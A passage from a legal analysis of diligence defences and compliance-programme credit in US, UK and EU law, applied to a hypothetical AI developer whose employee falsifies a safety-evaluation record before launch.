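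| UK failure-to-prevent offences | Full defence | The company proves that its procedures were adequate or reasonable |

EU competition law is the strictest. In 2007 the European Commission fined the lift maker Schindler about €144 million for taking part in cartels. Schindler wanted credit for its compliance programme, but the EU's Court of Justice dismissed its appeal in 2013. EU judges think a compliance programme, however welcome, does not change the fact that the cartel happened.

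The Model Penal Code's diligence defence mainly covers minor offences and regulatory offences that legislators clearly meant to apply to companies. It does not cover ordinary crimes, for which a company is liable only if the board or a senior manager was involved.

In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that an employer does not owe punitive damages when a manager discriminates despite the employer's good-faith efforts to comply with the law. The Court worried that employers would otherwise have less reason to adopt anti-discrimination policies.

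Australian prosecutors can prove that a company was at fault by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to create a culture of compliance. How the developer treats launch deadlines would be obvious evidence. If prosecutors rely on a senior manager's conduct instead, the company can avoid liability by proving that it was diligent.

Italy's Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 gives a company a defence even when the offender was a top manager, if the company proves that the manager fraudulently evaded a compliance programme it had properly implemented and supervised. In 2022 Italy's highest court cleared the construction company Impregilo, whose chairman and chief executive had changed figures in a press release drafted by the responsible departments.

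These laws differ partly because lawmakers disagree about how well courts can recognise a genuine compliance programme. A full defence rewards firms that spend money on prevention, but also those that are merely good at paperwork. Without any defence, a firm may prefer not to look for breaches because prosecutors can use what it finds, a problem the law professor Jennifer Arlen described in 1994. An AI developer in that position would have a reason not to compare its evaluation records with the test logs.

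### Unpreventable employee misconduct

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, can penalise an employer for exposing workers to danger even if an employee broke a company rule. The employer has a defence if the violation was due to "unpreventable employee misconduct". This defence would not cover a skipped cyber evaluation, which is not a workplace hazard. But judges have used it for decades to decide whether companies enforce their own rules, and under most diligence defences an AI developer would have to prove in much the same way that it enforces its own.

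Judge Gregg Costa listed the four elements that an employer must prove in *Angel Brothers Enterprises, Limited versus Martin Walsh* (2021):

1. It had work rules designed to prevent the violation.
2. It adequately communicated those rules to its employees.
3. It took steps to discover violations.
4. It effectively enforced the rules when it discovered violations.

Washington State has a similar test in its statute. Employers there must show effective enforcement "in practice and not just in theory", according to a directive from DOSH, the state's workplace-safety agency.

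SSA Pacific, a port cargo handler, proved all four. One of its supervisors broke the company's gangway rule by stepping onto a makeshift plank while trying to remove a hazard, and the company disciplined him under its policy. EHS Daily Advisor reports that an administrative law judge cancelled the citation, finding that SSA Pacific could have done nothing more to prevent the violation. The judge acknowledged that a supervisor's involvement usually suggests a lax safety programme, but considered this supervisor's conduct "idiosyncratic" and unforeseeable.

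Angel Brothers, a Texas construction company, failed on the fourth element. Its safety manager had told a foreman to start using a trench box, which protects workers if the trench walls collapse. The next day the foreman let a crew member work in the trench without one. He expected the job to take only ten to fifteen minutes, and installing the box would have taken longer and blocked a road junction. An OSHA inspector happened to visit while the man was in the trench.

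The federal commission that reviews OSHA's citations accepted that Angel Brothers had suitable rules and checked for violations. But the company carried out more than a thousand excavations a year and could document only two instances of discipline, both after OSHA had found the problem. The day before OSHA inspected the trench, the safety manager had found a pile of soil too close to it and disciplined nobody. The commission imposed a $35,000 penalty, and the appeals court upheld it by two votes to one.

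Judge Edith Jones, who dissented, thought the company had an excellent record, with four trenching citations in more than 6,000 excavations over five years. She also thought it unfair to criticise the company for not punishing the crew member, who had probably felt unable to refuse his foreman. She has a point about the crew member, but her argument from the company's record is much weaker, because OSHA inspected only five times and found violations on four of those visits. The company's safety manager also testified that he frequently found irregularities himself.

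The burden of proof probably decided the case. The commission had called the question of enforcement a close one, and the employer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The Fifth Circuit (2024) later relied on the decision in a case about cave-in protection. The law firm Keller and Heckman (2024) reports that the judges again did not accept discipline after the incident as sufficient proof of enforcement. A developer that dismisses its team lead after the losses become public would therefore prove very little about how it enforced its rules before.

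When a supervisor personally breaks the rule, some courts require OSHA to prove more. The Fourth Circuit reversed a decision against an electrical contractor because the trial judge had not required OSHA to prove that the company should have known of the violations, according to Justia's *New River Electrical Corp. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (2022). The Fifth Circuit likewise requires proof that the supervisor's misconduct was foreseeable. The Sixth and Seventh Circuits instead automatically treat the supervisor's knowledge as the company's.

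If this defence applied to the hypothetical developer, it would probably fail on the third element in version A, because nobody compared the lead's entry with the logs. A shortcut before a launch date would also be easy to foresee, if the court required proof of foreseeability. The developer would have a much better case if someone outside the team had routinely checked the logs and the lead had forged those too. It would also need to show that it had disciplined people for earlier, smaller breaches of its testing rules.

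The defence has almost no chance in version B. The vice-president knew of the breach, had the power to enforce the rule and did nothing, so the developer can hardly show effective enforcement.

### The UK offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud

Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to benefit its business. It has a full defence if it proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 applies the same model to fraud, with "reasonable" procedures in place of "adequate" ones. The fraud offence came into force on 1 September 2025, according to an article on Mondaq.

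The offence of failing to prevent fraud covers only large organisations. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says an organisation is large if it meets at least two of three criteria: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The invented developer easily meets the turnover and staff criteria.

Prosecutors must first prove that an employee or someone else acting for the organisation committed a fraud intending to benefit it or its clients. The Home Office's 2024 *Guidance for the offence of failure to prevent fraud* explains that benefiting the organisation need not be the employee's main motive, as in US federal law. The organisation must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures when the fraud took place, or that it was reasonable to have none.

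The guidance groups reasonable procedures under six principles: commitment from senior management, risk assessment, proportionate prevention measures, due diligence on people who act for the organisation, communication and training, and monitoring and review. Following them does not guarantee an acquittal, and departing from them does not automatically mean a conviction. Several of the more specific recommendations apply directly to a skipped evaluation:

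- The organisation should ask whether time pressure encourages staff to cut corners.
- It should record any decision not to guard against a particular risk, with the name and position of the person who made it.
- People who did not write the prevention plan should test it.
- Staff should know what happens to those who commit fraud, and middle managers should not encourage them to get round the rules.

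The Home Office considers it rarely reasonable for a company not to have assessed its risks. It also warns that a regulated company can't defend itself just by citing its existing compliance work. A developer would therefore have to show that the controls it adopted for SB 53 or the EU's AI Act could prevent this kind of fraud.

In one of the guidance's examples, a laboratory manager falsifies efficiency tests so that a manufacturer's heating appliances qualify for government grants. In another, the head of a technical department falsifies data about a company's discharges into a river. Both examples resemble the false evaluation record, and the employer could be guilty in either unless it had reasonable procedures.

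### Why the defence failed in Skansen Interiors

The first contested prosecution under section 7 of the Bribery Act was against Skansen Interiors, a London office-refurbishment company with about 30 employees. In 2013 it won two contracts worth £6 million after its managing director bribed a project manager involved in the tender. The company made two payments totalling £10,000, disguised as fees for services nobody provided. The managing director had promised a further £29,000.

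A new chief executive became suspicious in early 2014, started an investigation and introduced an anti-bribery policy. The managing director agreed to follow the policy but tried to make the last payment a few days later. The company stopped the payment, dismissed him and another director, and reported the matter to the police, but prosecutors still charged the company.

At trial, Skansen argued that a small firm in a single open-plan office did not need elaborate controls. It had general policies on honesty, one of which hung on the office walls, and several people had to approve each invoice. It also pointed out that it had stopped the largest bribe. A jury convicted it on 21 February 2018 (Simmons & Simmons, *First contested UK prosecution for failing to prevent bribery leads to conviction*, 2018). By then the company was dormant and had no assets, so the judge could only give it an absolute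 discharge, which is a conviction without punishment.

The jury gave no reasons, and the judge did not explain what procedures would have been adequate. *The Jury is Out on Compliance in the First Test*, by Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson, whose law firm defended Skansen, gives the best account of the arguments. According to them, the prosecution stressed that the company had no specific anti-bribery policy when the bribes were paid, had not responded to the 2010 Act, and had put nobody in charge of preventing bribery. It had few records of its efforts and no evidence that staff had read the general policies.

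The lawyers conclude that even a very small company may need documented controls aimed specifically at bribery. That seems right, but their account also contains a simpler explanation, which is that the people behind the bribes had the authority to override the financial controls. When someone questioned how the accounts team had recorded the false invoices, senior managers told the team to move them to an unrelated cost code. Stopping the last payment did little for the defence, because that happened under new management, after the company had paid the first two bribes.

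Skansen is a jury verdict about a tiny company, so it gives little guidance to a developer with 3,000 staff. BCL's *What Is To Come From The SFO In 2026* (2026) describes a newer case in which the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) accuses United Insurance Brokers of failing to prevent bribes to officials in Ecuador. A contested trial in that case could produce more guidance. No court is known to have decided what counts as reasonable procedures against fraud.

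Many companies will want to make their case before any trial. Under joint guidance from the SFO and the Crown Prosecution Service, prosecutors should now consider the defence when they decide whether to charge (Mondaq, *Major Law Reforms And Shifting SFO Guidance Impacts Corporate Criminal Enforcement*). *The Compliance Conundrum* (Mondaq, 2026) argues that failure-to-prevent offences have led to fewer prosecutions than many people expected but have changed how companies manage risk.

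In version A, a British prosecutor would have to prove that the team lead committed fraud and that the fraud had a sufficient connection to the UK, such as a customer there who lost money. If the lead didn't expect anyone outside the company to rely on the record, there might be no fraud for the developer to have prevented.

If there was a fraud, the developer's general code of honesty would not help it much more than Skansen's did. The developer would need evidence that it had considered the risk of false test records and acted on it, for example by having someone with no stake in the launch date check the logs. The developer relied on a single entry, so the defence would probably fail. An audit like the one in version C would improve its chances if the audit was already routine when the lead made the false record.

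Version B is worse for the developer because prosecutors may not need the failure-to-prevent offence. If the vice-president committed the fraud, they can charge the company under the senior-manager rule, and good procedures are no defence to that charge. If the vice-president knew but did not take part, prosecutors could still use the failure-to-prevent offence. The developer would then have to persuade a jury that its procedures were reasonable even though a senior manager knew they had failed and let the release go ahead.

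### Proposals for AI developers

Slabe's proposed offence would apply the British model to AI systems that cause serious harm. A statute would set the threshold for that harm, and prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Using a model inside the company would count as deployment, so the offence could cover an attack during testing, like the one on Hugging Face.

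The proposal is roughly a negligence offence in which the defendant must prove it was careful. Slabe argues for reversing the burden because the company has the evidence. The US Supreme Court has allowed legislatures to make defendants prove some defences, notably in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), but a developer might still argue that carelessness is the core of this offence and that the state should have to prove it.

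Developers would have a fairly good incentive to adopt checks that work and that they can later demonstrate to a jury, although some would surely spend more on the demonstration than on the checks. In version A, the outcome would depend on how the company controlled its evaluations, not on whether the lead meant to benefit the company. Compensation is the weak point. A conviction might lead a court to order a model withdrawn or to supervise the company's reforms, but customers would recover their $20 million only through a separate claim or a restitution order.

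Slabe rejects strict criminal liability, which would make diligence irrelevant to guilt. He argues that a conviction would carry less condemnation if the company could have proved that it did everything right, and that the threat of conviction might deter useful work.

Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes having experts judge diligence in advance. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose to seek certification from one of them. The body would audit each certified developer once a year. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims (civil claims for harm) when a user misuses its model. It would lose that immunity if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and it would remain liable for harm from its own internal use of a model, such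 as a model escaping during a test.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Someone cheated over the phone usually cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks developers should not have to pay for everything people do with a technology that has so many uses. He also worries that juries without technical expertise would set the industry's safety standards one case at a time. The telephone comparison is imperfect because AI developers try to build models that recognise and refuse dangerous requests, which phone companies don't design their networks to do.

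Certification would give developers a strong reason to meet the private body's standard but little reason to exceed it. They might also choose the most lenient body available. Ball argues that careful companies would avoid lax certifiers, because every developer a body certified would lose protection if the government revoked that body's licence for negligence. The threat of revocation would be less convincing if one body certified most of the industry, because officials might hesitate to expose all those companies to lawsuits at once.

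Suppose the invented developer was certified, and someone misused its model to cause the $20 million in losses. In version B, the vice-president's knowledge would probably make the developer's behaviour deceitful or reckless, so the customers could sue it. In version A, they would have to show that the lead's lie counted as the developer's deceit. If it didn't, relying on one record might be only ordinary negligence, in which case the developer would be immune. The customers could still sue whoever misused the model, if they could find that person and he or she had any money.

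Ball points out that only about half of the money paid in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% of damages under the federal vaccine injury programme. But that programme pays people who can no longer easily sue, and his outline includes no equivalent fund. He also suggests a weaker version, in which a certified developer would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, but victims could try to prove otherwise. That would be fairer to the customers in version A, who could use the false record as evidence.

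Gabriel Weil supports strict civil liability for frontier AI, under which even proof of perfect diligence would not excuse the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the advocacy group's model bill, limits strict liability to catastrophes. The bill would apply if a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted on its own.

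The strongest argument for strict liability is the Future of Life Institute's argument that victims cannot prove negligence when the relevant decisions are hidden inside a few companies. Under strict liability, the customers would only have to connect their losses to the model, without showing that finishing the evaluation would have prevented them. The $20 million is far below the bill's threshold for property damage, so the customers would need a broader rule like Weil's unless the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. Even then, purely financial losses would remain an obstacle, because the traditional rule for dangerous activities mainly covers physical harm to people and property.

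Strict liability can also encourage precautions that a court would never notice. Suppose a second check of the logs costs $1 million and removes a 10% chance of a $20 million loss. A developer that must pay for every loss avoids an average of $2 million in losses by adding the check. A developer liable only for negligence may skip it if it thinks no court would expect one. Critics reply that under strict liability developers would also pay for harm that no sensible precaution could have prevented, so they might abandon valuable products.

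The incentive disappears when the possible damage exceeds the company's assets. A developer worth $40 billion can lose no more than that, even if its model causes $500 billion in harm. Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe, so that companies pay for the danger before a disaster happens. The US nuclear industry uses insurance to guarantee money for victims, but *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that federal law caps liability at the maximum insurance the industry can get. An accident could therefore leave victims with losses far greater than the money available.

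## Work out how much a compliance programme reduces the penalty

A developer that has no diligence defence, or whose defence fails, may still pay less because of its compliance programme. In the United States, judges can consider the programme when setting the fine, and prosecutors can consider it earlier, when deciding whether to charge the company. The programme usually helps the company far more at the charging stage than at sentencing.

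### How federal judges calculate a company's fine

Judges start from a formula in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the chapter of the federal sentencing guidelines that deals with companies. They have to do the calculation, but since a Supreme Court decision in 2005 they have been free to impose a different fine if they explain why. The formula covers fraud, bribery, price-fixing and tax offences, among others, and has three steps:

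1. The judge finds the base fine. This is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain from the offence, the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offence.
2. The judge works out the culpability score, a points total that measures how far the company itself was to blame.
3. The score sets a minimum and a maximum multiplier. Multiplying the base fine by each gives the range for the final fine.

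| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 5 |
| Someone with real authority took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it | +1 to +5, depending on rank and the size of the company |
| A recent conviction, or repeated civil findings, for similar misconduct | +1 or +2 |
| The offence violated a court order or a condition of probation | +1 or +2 |
| The company obstructed the investigation | +3 |
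| The company had an effective compliance programme at the time | −3 |
| It reported itself promptly, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | −5 |
| It cooperated fully and accepted responsibility, without reporting itself | −2 |
| It only accepted responsibility | −1 |

At a score of five the multipliers are 1 and 2, so the fine falls between the base fine and twice that amount. Each point changes the minimum multiplier by 0.2 and the maximum by 0.4. The multipliers stop rising at ten points, where they are 2 and 4. At zero or below they are 0.05 and 0.2.

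### What earns the three points, and what forfeits them

To qualify for the credit, a programme must be "generally effective in preventing and detecting criminal conduct". Failing to prevent or detect one offence does not disqualify it. The company needs written standards, a board that oversees the programme and a senior person responsible for it. The people who run it day to day must have adequate resources and direct access to the board. The company also has to train its staff, audit their conduct, give them a way to report crimes without fear of retaliation, and discipline offenders consistently. Under the guidelines, a large company needs a more formal programme than a small one.

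A safety policy alone probably would not qualify. It might require a cyber evaluation before release to guard against a dangerous model, but the guidelines concern crime, such as sending a false test record to a government customer. Under the guidelines, for example, a company whose salespeople have some freedom in how they describe a product should have standards for preventing fraud. A developer whose testers write up results for customers faces much the same risk. Ignoring applicable regulations or industry practice also counts against a programme, so a developer that often broke its SB 53 framework could find it harder to earn the credit in a fraud case.

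A company with a good programme still loses the three points if it unreasonably delays reporting an offence after learning of it, though it may take a reasonable time to investigate first. With one exception, it also loses them if a senior executive, the head of a unit with at least 200 employees or anyone responsible for the programme took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. If someone of lower rank but with substantial authority did any of these things, the judge presumes that the programme was ineffective, but the company can try to prove otherwise.

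The exception lets a company keep the reduction if its programme catches an offence by its own executives. The person who runs the programme must report directly to the board, and nobody who runs it can have been involved in the offence. The programme must detect the offence before outsiders do or are likely to, and the company must promptly tell the authorities.

### The invented case

Suppose a federal court convicts the invented developer of fraud over the submission to its federal customer, and finds that the developer knowingly or recklessly caused the $20 million in losses through the false record. The base fine is then $20 million, or the developer's gain from the early release if that was larger.

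| | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, no effective programme | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $20–40 million |
| Version A, effective programme | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $8–16 million |
| Version B | 5 + 4 = 9 | 1.8 to 3.6 | $36–72 million |
| Version C, effective programme | 5 − 3 − 5 = −3 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $1–4 million |

The figures for version A assume that the team lead had no substantial authority, which a prosecutor could dispute. The guidelines define the term to include people outside management who have substantial discretion, such as someone who can approve significant contracts. A lead whose signature allows a frontier model to go on sale may well qualify. If so, the developer's score would rise by two points, and its range without a programme would rise to $28–56 million. To get credit for a programme, the developer would also have to overcome the presumption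 that it was ineffective. If it succeeded, its score would be four and its range $16–32 million. The lead's efforts to hide the false record from the developer would not add the three points for obstruction, because those apply only when someone obstructs justice on the company's behalf.

In version B, the vice-president knew of the offence and took no reasonable steps to stop it, which counts as condoning it. The guidelines count the head of a major business unit as high-level personnel, and the developer has between 1,000 and 4,999 employees, so the judge adds four points. A company with 5,000 employees would get five. The developer also gets no credit for its programme because the vice-president was involved.

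A court may not be able to impose a fine at the top of the range in version B, because a separate federal statute generally limits the fine for one felony to the greatest of $500,000, twice the gain or twice the loss. With a $20 million loss, the maximum on a single count is $40 million. Prosecutors who want more than $500,000 must prove the gain or loss to a jury.

In version C, self-reporting alone brings the score to zero, and a lower score does not reduce the range any further. The developer would therefore face a fine of $1–4 million even if the judge refused the three points for the programme, though a judge may choose a lower fine within the range if the score is below zero. The programme helped mainly because its audit found the false record while there was still time to report it.

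The same is true if an audit catches the vice-president. If the developer reported immediately and met all the conditions of the exception, the score would be 5 + 4 − 3 − 5 = 1, for a range of $4–8 million. If it reported immediately but did not meet the exception, perhaps because its head of compliance answered to the general counsel rather than the board, the score would be 4 and the range $16–32 million, four times as high.

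None of these reductions applies to restitution, the money a court orders a convicted company to pay its victims. If the court orders the full $20 million, the total cost is $21–24 million in version C and $40–60 million in version A without a programme. The gap is still large, but proportionally much narrower than the gap between the fines alone.

The base fine can matter more than the score. If the developer caused the losses only negligently, the judge could not use them directly as the base fine. A fraud with a $20 million loss normally has an offence level of at least 27. For offences from 1 November 2026, the table in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) gives $10 million for level 27. The previous table, which still applies to earlier offences, gives $8.5 million.

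The base fine would be lower still if prosecutors could not connect the losses to the false record. In cases of fraud over defective product testing, the guidelines count the money a company saved by not testing properly as a gain. If the developer saved $300,000 by leaving the evaluation unfinished, and made no extra profit from launching early, its base fine would be about $600,000. The programme credit would then save the developer a few hundred thousand dollars at most, perhaps less than the cost of arguing for the credit.

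### Why almost no convicted company gets the credit

According to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations in the thirty fiscal years to 2021, and only 11 received the credit for an effective compliance programme. Just 1.5% got the larger reduction for reporting themselves.

The main reason is that 89.6% of the organisations had no compliance programme. Most were small, with 70.4% employing fewer than 50 people, and the median fine was only $100,000. But if that percentage applies to the whole group, roughly 500 organisations did have a programme, and only about one in fifty of those got the credit. Many of the others probably missed out because senior people were involved in the crime. Among organisations sentenced under the fine formula, 58.3% received extra points because people with authority took part in the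 crime or tolerated it, which often rules out the credit or makes it hard to get.

The count also leaves out companies that prosecutors decided not to charge and those that settled without a conviction, which are the companies most likely to have had good programmes. Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective programme may itself contribute to prosecution. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a programme helps a company, but they show that a large developer should not plan on a reduced penalty at sentencing.

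### Morgan Stanley and the decision not to charge

Morgan Stanley is the best-known example of a compliance programme helping a company before any charge against it. Garth Peterson, a managing director in the bank's Shanghai property business, persuaded it to sell a stake in a building there to what he said was a state-owned Chinese company. The buyer was actually a shell company that he controlled with a Chinese official and a Canadian lawyer. They bought the stake below its market value, making an immediate paper profit of more than $2.5 million. In April 2012, Peterson pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the bank's internal accounting controls, and a judge later sentenced him to nine months in prison.

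The Justice Department did not charge Morgan Stanley and, unusually for the time, publicly explained why. Between 2002 and 2008, the bank had trained groups of staff in Asia on anti-corruption rules 54 times. It had trained Peterson seven times and reminded him of the rules at least 35 times. It also made employees certify that they were complying, audited particular business units and checked its business partners.

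It is hard to tell how much the programme contributed to the result. Morgan Stanley had also reported the matter itself and cooperated throughout, which might have been enough on its own. Peterson had also cheated the bank by getting it to sell an asset too cheaply to a company he partly owned, so prosecutors would have struggled to show that he meant to benefit his employer.

The hypothetical team lead falsified a record to get the developer's product out on time, which makes the developer a less sympathetic defendant. The developer could still learn from Morgan Stanley, which could show what it had taught the employee involved, and when. Equivalent evidence would show that the developer had taught the lead when an evaluation counts as complete and had checked some of the lead's earlier entries.

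### The Justice Department's policy of March 2026

Prosecutors have since replaced some of that discretion with published terms. On 10 March 2026, the Justice Department issued a policy on companies that report their own crimes. It covers all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust, which has a separate programme, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains. The policy provides for three outcomes:

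| Outcome | When it applies | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Declination (a decision not to prosecute) | The company voluntarily reports the misconduct, cooperates fully and repairs its failings in good time, with no aggravating circumstances | No criminal fine and no monitor |
| Non-prosecution agreement (prosecutors hold back charges while the company keeps its promises) | The company narrowly misses the conditions for a declination | A term under three years, no monitor, and 50–75% off the low end of the guideline range |
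| Another resolution | The company meets neither standard | Whatever the prosecutor considers right, possibly including a lower fine |

A company that gets a declination still has to give up its profits from the offence and compensate victims, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Solidifies Its Universal Policy for Corporate Cooperation Credits* (2026). Particle.news' *DOJ Unifies Corporate Self-Disclosure Policy Across the Department* (2026) reports the terms of the middle outcome. These are less generous than the terms the department's Criminal Division adopted in May 2025, which gave companies in this position a flat 75% reduction.

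Aggravating circumstances include pervasive or especially serious misconduct, according to Davis Polk's *DOJ Announces Self-Disclosure Policy All Criminal Cases* (2026). Prosecutors may still grant a declination in these cases, but it is at their discretion. An appendix adds factors that qualify the policy's fairly simple wording, and Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ Increases Certainty for Companies Disclosing Wrongdoing* (2026) advises companies to consider the criteria carefully with a lawyer before reporting anything.

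*Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (Mondaq, 2026) notes that the department-wide policy keeps the three-part structure of the May 2025 version. In that version, the middle outcome was mainly for companies that had reported in good faith but too late for the report to count as voluntary, and for those with aggravating circumstances. A report counted as voluntary only if the company made it reasonably promptly and before there was an imminent threat that the offence would come out.

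A report to the wrong office may not qualify under the policy. Companies must report to the appropriate part of the Justice Department, although Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) says that some reports to other agencies may qualify. Federal contractors often have a separate duty to report credible evidence of fraud to the customer agency's inspector general. The invented developer would be wise to notify the Justice Department and the inspector general at the same time.

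In version C, the developer would have a good claim to a declination. With one, it would avoid both a conviction, which could threaten its federal contracts, and the $1–4 million criminal fine that would follow. It would still owe compensation. California could still seek penalties under SB 53, and the developer's report to federal prosecutors might become evidence in that case or in a customer's lawsuit.

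Version B could fall under the middle outcome if the company's directors discovered what the vice-president had done but reported it a little too late. Cooperating and accepting responsibility would take two points off the score, bringing it to seven, and the low end of the range would be $28 million. A reduction of 50–75% would leave a fine of $7–14 million. If a journalist or a customer exposed the false record first, the developer would be relying on the prosecutor's discretion. The developer in version A would be too, because it did not know there was anything to report.

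A company can qualify for a declination even if it had no effective compliance programme at the time of the offence. The policy mostly rewards reporting and repair, and a programme helps a company discover what it has to report. Prosecutors also use their own checklist to assess the quality of the programme when they judge whether the company has repaired its failings. Like other Justice Department policies, this one gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

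### How the EU and the UK set fines

The EU's AI Act has no points system. When the Commission fines the provider of a general-purpose model under Article 101, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate and appropriate. It must also take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice or to the Commission during a formal discussion of a model's systemic risks.

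Compliance programmes do not appear in this list. When national authorities set fines for most other breaches of the Act, Article 99 requires them to consider the technical and organisational measures the company had in place, whether it reported the infringement itself, and how far it cooperated. The omission here therefore looks deliberate. The Commission, which gives no credit for compliance programmes in competition cases, could argue that lawmakers chose to treat model providers the same way. A provider would answer that a fine is disproportionate if it is set without regard to serious efforts at prevention. That argument seems strong enough to get some reduction in a clear case, but nobody can calculate the amount in advance.

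Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives a provider a more definite argument, since the Commission has to take the commitments into account, but the Act doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A signatory that mostly kept its commitments would expect a lower fine, while the Commission might consider one that knowingly broke them more culpable than a company that never signed. Version C of the invented case should bring the lowest fine, because the infringement was short and the developer corrected it.

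English judges, like American judges, use multipliers. For corporate fraud and bribery, they usually multiply the company's gross gain by between 20% and 400%, depending on how much the company was to blame. A company that failed to prevent bribery can be placed in the lowest category of blame if it made some effort at prevention, even one too weak to be a defence. Evidence of that effort is therefore worth presenting again at sentencing, even though it did not clear the company at trial.

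### Why a small reduction may not be enough

A good programme prevents some violations, but it also uncovers others that would have stayed hidden. Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994 that the second effect can outweigh the first, so a company that polices itself can pay more in fines than one that does not.

Suppose a company's employees commit ten violations a year, and the authorities learn of 10% of them and fine the company $20 million each time. A compliance programme halves the number of violations but raises the chance of detection to 40%, because audits leave records and auditors may tell the authorities what they found.

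| | Violations | Detected | Fine for each | Expected fines per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10 | 1 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Programme, no credit | 5 | 2 | $20 million | $40 million |
| Programme, fine cut by half | 5 | 2 | $10 million | $20 million |
| Programme, three points off a score of five | 5 | 2 | $8 million | $16 million |

The programme benefits the public by halving the number of violations, but it doubles the company's expected fines. Halving each fine would return expected fines to their original level but wouldn't cover the cost of the programme. If the programme costs $5 million a year, each fine has to fall by more than 62.5%, to below $7.5 million, before the programme saves the company money.

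At a score of five, the three-point credit cuts the fine by 60%, which passes the first test but not the second. The company would pay $21 million, made up of $16 million in expected fines and $5 million for the programme, compared with $20 million for doing nothing. The credit is worth proportionately less to companies with higher scores, and would cut the fine by only 37.5% for a company with eight points. In a 2012 article, Arlen argued that the guidelines had failed partly because they offered large companies too little for policing themselves. Self-reporting can change the result by lowering the score to zero or below, which can bring the $20 million fine down to $1 million.

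Fines are only part of the cost of being caught. Suppose the company must also pay $20 million in compensation for each violation, but only if it is detected. Without a programme, the company expects to pay $40 million a year in fines and compensation together. If it has a programme and prosecutors decline to charge it every time, it pays no fines but still expects to pay $40 million a year in compensation. The company is therefore worse off by whatever it spends on the programme.

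In 1997, Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed a better solution than making victims bear their own losses, which was to raise the penalty for companies that fail to police themselves or to report what they find. In the example, a $50 million fine would bring the yearly cost for a company without a programme to $70 million, compared with $45 million for a company that pays for its programme, reports everything and compensates its victims. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which leaves little room for such a difference.

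The result depends heavily on how likely outsiders are to discover violations without the company's help. If outsiders already discovered 30% of violations, the company with no programme would expect three fines a year, or $60 million, and the programme would reduce that to $40 million even with no credit. At present, outsiders would probably discover few skipped evaluations, because the records are inside the company and a model that missed a test looks the same as one that passed. Arlen's problem is therefore likely to be worse for AI developers than for construction companies, whose trenches an inspector can see from the road. Protecting whistleblowers and requiring outside audits would reduce the problem.

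The 10% and 40% are illustrations, and nobody has good figures for AI companies. Developers may also run a programme for reasons other than fear of fines, such as avoiding the release of a dangerous model or satisfying a large customer. But if the law makes honest auditing expensive, it depends on those other motives to get developers to audit honestly.

### Whether the credit rewards paperwork

Kimberly Krawiec, an American law professor, argued in 2003 that there was little evidence that internal compliance structures reduce misconduct. She added that companies could adopt them mostly for show, and that courts would have trouble telling which ones were genuine. On this view, credit for a programme lowers the penalty for companies that can afford good lawyers, and the training sessions and signed certificates that impress a prosecutor may have little effect on what employees do. In 1999,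 William Laufer had compared compliance spending to insurance and suggested that senior managers who feel protected by it may take less care.

The Morgan Stanley case gives the critics some support. Seven training sessions and 35 reminders did not stop Peterson, and both figures measure how much the bank did rather than whether it worked. An AI developer could easily produce similar numbers by emailing every employee monthly about its safety policy.

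Defenders of the credit can point out that judges have given it to only 11 organisations in thirty years. A senior manager's involvement in the offence usually forfeits it, which deals with the worst kind of sham, where the people who publish the rules also break them. But these safeguards apply only to sentencing. Prosecutors make their decisions in private, and although the Justice Department often publishes the result, outsiders rarely see enough of the evidence to judge whether a company's programme was any good.

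A more convincing reply is to reward actions that are hard to fake. A company that reports a crime the authorities did not know about gives up the chance that the crime would stay hidden, whatever its training records look like. The five points for self-reporting and the March 2026 policy both work this way. So does EU competition law, which can grant full immunity to the first company that reports a cartel. A company could still abuse this by reporting a junior employee's offence to draw attention away from an executive's, which is one reason prosecutors insist on full cooperation and want to know who was responsible.

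Rewarding only self-reports would give a company that never checks for breaches little reason to start. In version A, the developer had nothing to report because nobody had checked. A larger reward for reporting would not have changed that unless the developer also expected a higher penalty for failing to check. The programme credit is meant to create that difference in penalty, but does so weakly. It would work better if judges reserved it for companies that had found breaches through their own audits and corrected them, since a programme that exists only on paper seldom finds any.

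## Gather the evidence that the policy is enforced

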